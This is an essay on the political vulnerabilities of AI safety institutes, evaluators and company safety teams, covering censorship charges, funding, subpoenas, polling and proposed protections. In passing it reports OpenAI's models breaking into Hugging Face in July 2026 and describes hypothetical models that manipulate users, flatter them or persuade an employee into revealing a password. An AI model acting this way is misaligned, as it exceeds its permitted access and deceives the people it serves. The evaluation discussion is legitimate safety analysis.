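Critics used federal funding as an argument, and the administration later used it as a means of punishment. Cruz's staff counted more than a hundred National Science Foundation grants for misinformation research between 2021 and 2023, worth over $66 million. One gave the University of Wisconsin $5 million for a dashboard showing public officials which false claims were spreading. Another gave George Washington University $5 million to help journalists who believed they were the targets of harassment campaigns. The sums are undisputed, but helping harassed journalists doesn't remove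 anyone's posts, so the label "censorship" is contested.

Investigators could also obtain private messages, as the Senate committee did with a group chat in which a Meta manager warned other companies that an inspector general was examining CISA's work with them. Refusing to hand over a document can do as much harm as an awkward message. For eight months, the Department of Homeland Security resisted requests for a memo that set up a group of lawyers to advise on new technology. The memo was dull, but the resistance let the committee present it as hidden.

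Broad words such as "harm" and "safety" helped critics extend the argument to AI. In a letter to the attorney general that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz wrote that some academics see severe risks to "safety", which they define as disinformation, bias and risks to the environment. He cited an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but left out that it also covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. Because the report grouped all of these subjects under "safety", he could quote the parts he disliked and dismiss the whole.

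### How far AI safety institutions share these weaknesses

| | Government institutes | Nonprofit evaluators | Outside auditors | Company safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel to companies about lawful speech | Regular private contact, mostly about weapons and hacking | Contact when a developer invites them | Constant contact under contract | They write the refusal rules themselves |
| Disputed ground truth | Little in cyber tests, much in tests of political narratives | Depends on the test | Depends on the standard they apply | Unavoidable, since users ask about everything |
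| Staff or donors seen as partisan | Leaders change with the administration | Serious, because of links to effective altruism | Little so far | Serious at Anthropic |
| Federal money | Complete dependence | Usually little | Indirect, through clients | Indirect, through contracts |
| Records open to subpoena | Yes, and to freedom of information requests | Yes, with few lawyers to respond | Yes, including clients' secrets | Yes, with large legal departments |
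| Elastic words | Fewer since 2025 | "Alignment", "catastrophic risk" | Whatever the standard contains | "Harm" in usage policies |

Government institutes depend entirely on politicians, as Howard Lutnick showed in 2025 when he renamed the American one CAISI and redirected its work. Their main protection against the censorship charge is that they have mostly tested models for abilities such as hacking. CAISI gave up some of that protection when it scored Chinese models on political narratives.

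Nonprofit evaluators have few federal grants to lose, but many rely on a small number of donors. Redwood Research, which investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of effective altruism, the movement that Pete Hegseth denounced when he blacklisted Anthropic. Stan also reports that the next wave of Coefficient's money depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. A hostile committee could use that dependence to question Redwood's independence, even if its findings about OpenAI were sound.

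Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. Because the auditors will work for the firms they examine, critics are more likely to accuse them of leniency than of censorship, unless the standards due in January cover how AI models answer political questions.

Company safety teams most resemble the trust and safety departments of social media firms. They decide what a chatbot will refuse, so they affect what users can read. If *Moody* extends to chatbots, the First Amendment protects those decisions from government interference. But officials can still pressure the teams through federal contracts, consumer-protection inquiries and visas for foreign staff.

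### A weapons test and an election test

The difference between testing a dangerous ability and judging speech is easiest to see in two imaginary experiments.

In one example, an institute wants to know whether a model helps people build a biological weapon. It recruits 200 volunteers without laboratory training and randomly splits them into two equal groups, one allowed to use the model and the other only ordinary internet search. Everyone attempts a harmless procedure that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. Biologists mark the results against a checklist they wrote beforehand, without knowing which group each volunteer was in. Ten people in the search group and 25 in the model group succeed, so the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The developer adds safeguards, the institute repeats the experiment with new volunteers, and the difference falls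 to one percentage point.

Critics of this test could object that the harmless procedure may be much easier than the real one, that 200 volunteers may be too few, or that experts may disagree about how large an increase is alarming. Better experiments can answer most of these objections, and neither party gains from a particular answer. The safeguards do restrict lawful speech, because the model may now refuse some questions from students and vaccine researchers, but it does so regardless of their politics.

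In the other experiment, the institute asks a model 200 questions to find out whether it spreads falsehoods about elections. Of these, 120 concern rules, such as the last day to register in Ohio, and the model gets six wrong. The other 80 concern live disputes, such as whether postal voting is safe. One marker counts any suggestion that postal ballots carry a higher risk of fraud as false, and finds 34 bad answers. A second marker considers that suggestion defensible if the model adds that proven fraud is rare, and finds four. The same 200 answers therefore give an error rate of 20% with the first marker and 5% with the second.

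The problem gets worse when the institute reports its findings. If it follows the first marker and tells the developer about 40 falsehoods, a federal agency will have sent a company a list of statements about elections that it objects to. The institute's email would look very much like the ones CISA sent to platforms. The developer may then retrain the model to please the agency, which would change the answers millions of people get on a question that divides the parties.

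The institute could avoid most of this by keeping only the 120 questions about rules, because state law determines the correct answers. It would still learn whether a chatbot tells people to vote on the wrong day, but not whether it invents stories of stolen ballots, which may do more damage.

The election test is easier to defend in one respect, because the institute could publish every question and answer. A detailed account of the weapons test might help an attacker, so the public has to trust people it cannot check. An institute that tests only for weapons will therefore face fewer complaints about speech but more about secrecy.

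### Persuasion, manipulation and conspiracy beliefs

Political persuasion is one of several possible dangers that fall between these two experiments, and an evaluator can measure it without deciding who is right. Suppose 900 people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. A third then talk to a model that argues for the tax, a third to the same model arguing against it, and a third to the same model about cooking. If average support rises by eight points in the first group, falls by three in the second and does not change in the third, the model is persuasive in both directions but more so in favour of the tax. The measurement is neutral as long as the evaluator reports both directions.

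Deciding what to do with the result is difficult because persuasion is a normal part of politics, and a candidate who uses AI to write a better speech has done nothing wrong. If a government institute told a developer to make its model less persuasive about taxes, it would be weakening lawful political speech, even if it treated both sides alike. The institute could reasonably publish the figures and leave the remedy to developers and voters. Universities could do the same research with less risk of appearing to give orders.

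Manipulation is a better target for safety work because it concerns the method as well as the effect. A model manipulates someone if it invents evidence, pretends to be a human friend or conceals that a sponsor has paid for its advice. An evaluator can check for each of these without judging the opinion the model is promoting. Expanding the category to include emotional appeals or one-sided arguments would make it political again, since campaigners of every party use both. An institute would do well to write a short list of forbidden methods before testing and resist adding to it afterwards.

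Conspiracy beliefs are the hardest of the three to test because the evaluator has to judge what is true, and a supposed conspiracy theory may later gain official support, as the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory did. A safer design uses only claims that nobody in mainstream politics defends, such as a faked moon landing, and measures whether the model grows more supportive as the user insists. This would detect the habit of agreeing with users, which *AI Pandering* found in political conversations, without making the evaluator rule on a live dispute. It would miss some important beliefs, including false ones about vaccines. A medical body could examine those with more authority than a security institute, though critics may not trust it either.

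### How partisan AI safety has become

Voters are far less divided over AI regulation than politicians are. Vanderbilt University asked Americans whether they favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured how many thought the government had done "too little" to regulate it. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* covers a survey on whether AI would threaten humanity's future.

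Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. It asked which of two opposing worries about regulating artificial intelligence they felt more strongly, then asked a similar question about regulating business in general.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Axios | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
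| Cobb County Courier | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| Demand Progress, on AI | The worry that most voters chose | 71% | 62% |
| Demand Progress, on business in general | The worry that most Republicans chose | 27% | 61% |

The two Demand Progress questions are the most telling because the same people answered both. The parties were 34 points apart on regulating business but only nine apart on regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

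Republicans and Democrats disagree more when pollsters ask about particular policies. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties still differ on regulation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The Republican preference is awkward for CAISI, which does some of its testing with the British institute. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

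Republicans and Democrats are also diverging in their opinions of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris poll, the two groups viewed the companies about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats' views were much worse and Republicans' had improved. In a survey by Navigator Research, favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 17 points among Republicans and by two among Democrats. If this divergence continues, Republican voters may come to see restrictions on AI companies as a Democratic cause, even though many of them now want such restrictions.

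Lawmakers of both parties have sponsored safety bills. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Energy Department. Two of the best-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, had Democratic sponsors, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Republican officials in other states have also tried to pass AI legislation. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes Governor Ron DeSantis's failed AI "bill of rights" in Florida and a Utah safety bill that the Trump administration told state Republicans it "categorically opposed".

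The accident at Hugging Face brought the parties closer for a time. Senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). House members of both parties urged their leaders to act on such "warning shots" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). That September, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic led three senators "from opposite ends of the AI debate" to support the same bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026).

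The administration moved in the other direction that month. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump called fear of AI a hoax and compared it to "Russiagate", and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase closely resembles "censorship-industrial complex", and the accusation is similar, that donors, nonprofits and officials are working together while pretending to be independent.

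The claim that effective altruism leans left has some basis. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left. But the survey covered the movement, not the staff of safety organisations, and testers' political views do not show that their tests are biased. The campaign may not have persuaded the public. Forlini reports that opposition to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

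### Demands on safety nonprofits and their funders

Cruz tried to use foreign-lobbying law against a safety organisation before the House staff published their December 2024 report. In his letter to the attorney general that November, he argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Centre was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz added that the Centre's staff had lobbied in Washington, answered federal consultations and spoken at a Senate forum, and that NIST had cited its work in draft guidance on misuse.

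The Act requires people who do political work in the United States under a foreign principal's direction, or with its money, to disclose it. Americans have a fair interest in knowing who is trying to shape their laws, and Cruz noted that the exemption for academic work does not cover groups that also campaign. But he called the Centre itself a foreign "principal", although it is a principal's agents who must register. He also linked the registration question to a warning that European AI rules would bring censorship, although the conference was about severe risks from advanced models.

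Cruz has also examined the Future of Privacy Forum's federal grants. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* says he objected to the forum's support for AI rules that he associated with "policing speech" and diversity programmes. The forum had helped create the original Texas AI bill, which would have required testing before use. Cruz chose this nonprofit partly because of the laws it supported, although asking how a nonprofit spent public money is ordinary oversight.

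AI companies have also applied pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed small groups that had criticised it, including The Midas Project and Encode, which had worked on SB 53. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin as saying that OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill. Calvin considered OpenAI's lawsuit against Elon Musk a pretext, because Musk had not funded Encode or been involved with SB 53. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

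A company may investigate whether a rival is secretly paying its critics, but that does not explain why it needed a lawyer's messages about a state bill. The burden was also very unequal. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

In 2026 Republicans in Congress concentrated on foreign money behind opposition to data centres. In a July letter, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate whether advocacy groups were breaking disclosure laws (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They relied mainly on research by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, and also cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. In September the House committee chairmen Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the Internal Revenue Service to examine tax-exempt groups (Nomani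 and Mizell, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, 2026). Covert Chinese funding would be a serious matter, but neither request targeted organisations that test models.

Criticism in conservative publications has come closer to targeting the evaluators. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies were supporting groups that warned about AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accused a network of political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits of a "premeditated effort" to build support for a slowdown. Readers should know about shared donors, but people who agree and take money from the same foundation will often say similar things without any secret plan. Even when they do coordinate, campaigning for a law is legal.

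The tax authorities could do much more damage than the press. The IRS has opened at least four criminal investigations as part of a wider crackdown on left-wing groups, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The *Times* could not identify the subjects, and there is no public evidence that any of them works on AI. A foundation that funds AI safety still has reason to take the news seriously, because the Defense Department had attacked effective altruism by name two months earlier.

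### Proposed protections and their costs

A narrow security mandate is the protection governments have tried, and Peter Kyle in Britain and Lutnick in the United States both chose it in 2025. It makes the censorship charge much harder to sustain, because an institute that never assesses AI models' political answers has no list of them to send to a developer.

The greatest drawback of limiting an institute's mandate to cyberattacks and weapons is that other real harms go unexamined. A lender's software may turn down qualified applicants because of their race, a chatbot may encourage a child to hurt himself, and an image tool may generate fake nude pictures of a classmate. Universities could study these harms, but the administration cancelled grants for related work, and regulators usually act only after somebody has been hurt. A government that narrows its institute's mandate should therefore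 say who will examine the other harms and fund that work.

Narrowing the work to catastrophic risks may also replace one political attack with another. When Trump and Sacks attacked AI "doomers" in September 2026, they objected to warnings about catastrophe, not to rules about speech.

An institute established by statute would be harder to redirect by press release. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to authorise the AI Safety Institute in law, but it did not pass that Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee wants legal limits on CAISI before any new AI regulation. One law could both authorise and limit CAISI by listing the dangers it may test for and forbidding it to score lawful opinions. But Congress had unanimously passed a statute for CISA, and according to the committee, the agency's staff still went beyond it. Legislators would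 also have to amend the law whenever a new danger appeared, and a hostile majority could then add a duty to test for "ideological bias".

Both the Senate committee and FIRE propose publishing officials' contacts with companies. A public log would let critics see whether an institute had asked about nerve agents or about immigration, and it would give honest officials evidence to answer accusations. But developers may share less about a model's weakness if they expect it to be made public soon afterward. An institute could publish the date, participants and general subject at once and withhold technical details until the developer had fixed the fault. Some people will still see the list of meetings as sinister.

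A government could study speech questions and test AI capabilities in separate offices. The Senate committee's complaint about Biden's broad definition of red-teaming lends some support to this split, though the committee would probably prefer that nobody in government did the speech work. One team could test for hacking and weapons while a university or a civil-rights agency studied bias, with separate budgets and reports. But a separate speech unit would be very easy to abolish, and some dangers involve both speech and capabilities. For example, a model that talks an employee into revealing a password is using persuasion to commit a cyberattack, and each team might leave it to the other.

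Politically mixed governance could make it harder to dismiss an institution as one party's project. In July 2026 Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million effort to win conservative support (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A nonprofit evaluator could go beyond outreach by giving conservatives and free-speech advocates real authority on its board. But members chosen for their party might bargain over findings that should depend on evidence. Formal balance is also fragile in government. The law lets no party hold more than three of the FTC's five seats, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and the commission approved its draft on AI accuracy 2–0.

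The case for more diverse funding comes largely from the nonprofits' critics, whose charges of hidden coordination depend on the same few donors funding many groups. Donations by AI executives add to the impression of coordination. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported one by Dario Amodei in July. An evaluator could limit the share of its budget that comes from any single source and publish the figures. But if the money came from companies, they would be paying for judgments on their own products, and federal money may come with political conditions. The budget office has proposed grant rules that require nonprofits to align with the administration's priorities, according to House Administration Committee Democrats' *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026). A small evaluator that turned down its main donor to diversify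 its funding might have to stop testing.

Legal defence would help the groups least able to pay for it. Democrats on the House Administration Committee, who are not neutral, complain that nonprofits are spending limited resources on "baseless and ideologically driven" congressional investigations. The Midas Project's experience suggests that the problem is not confined to Congress. Several evaluators could share a fund to pay for lawyers and, before any demand arrives, for advice on keeping records. The fund would take money away from research, and if the same foundations paid for it, critics would count it as more evidence of a network. A lawyer can often persuade a congressional committee to narrow a subpoena, but courts seldom block one, so even an evaluator with a lawyer will usually have to hand over some of its messages.
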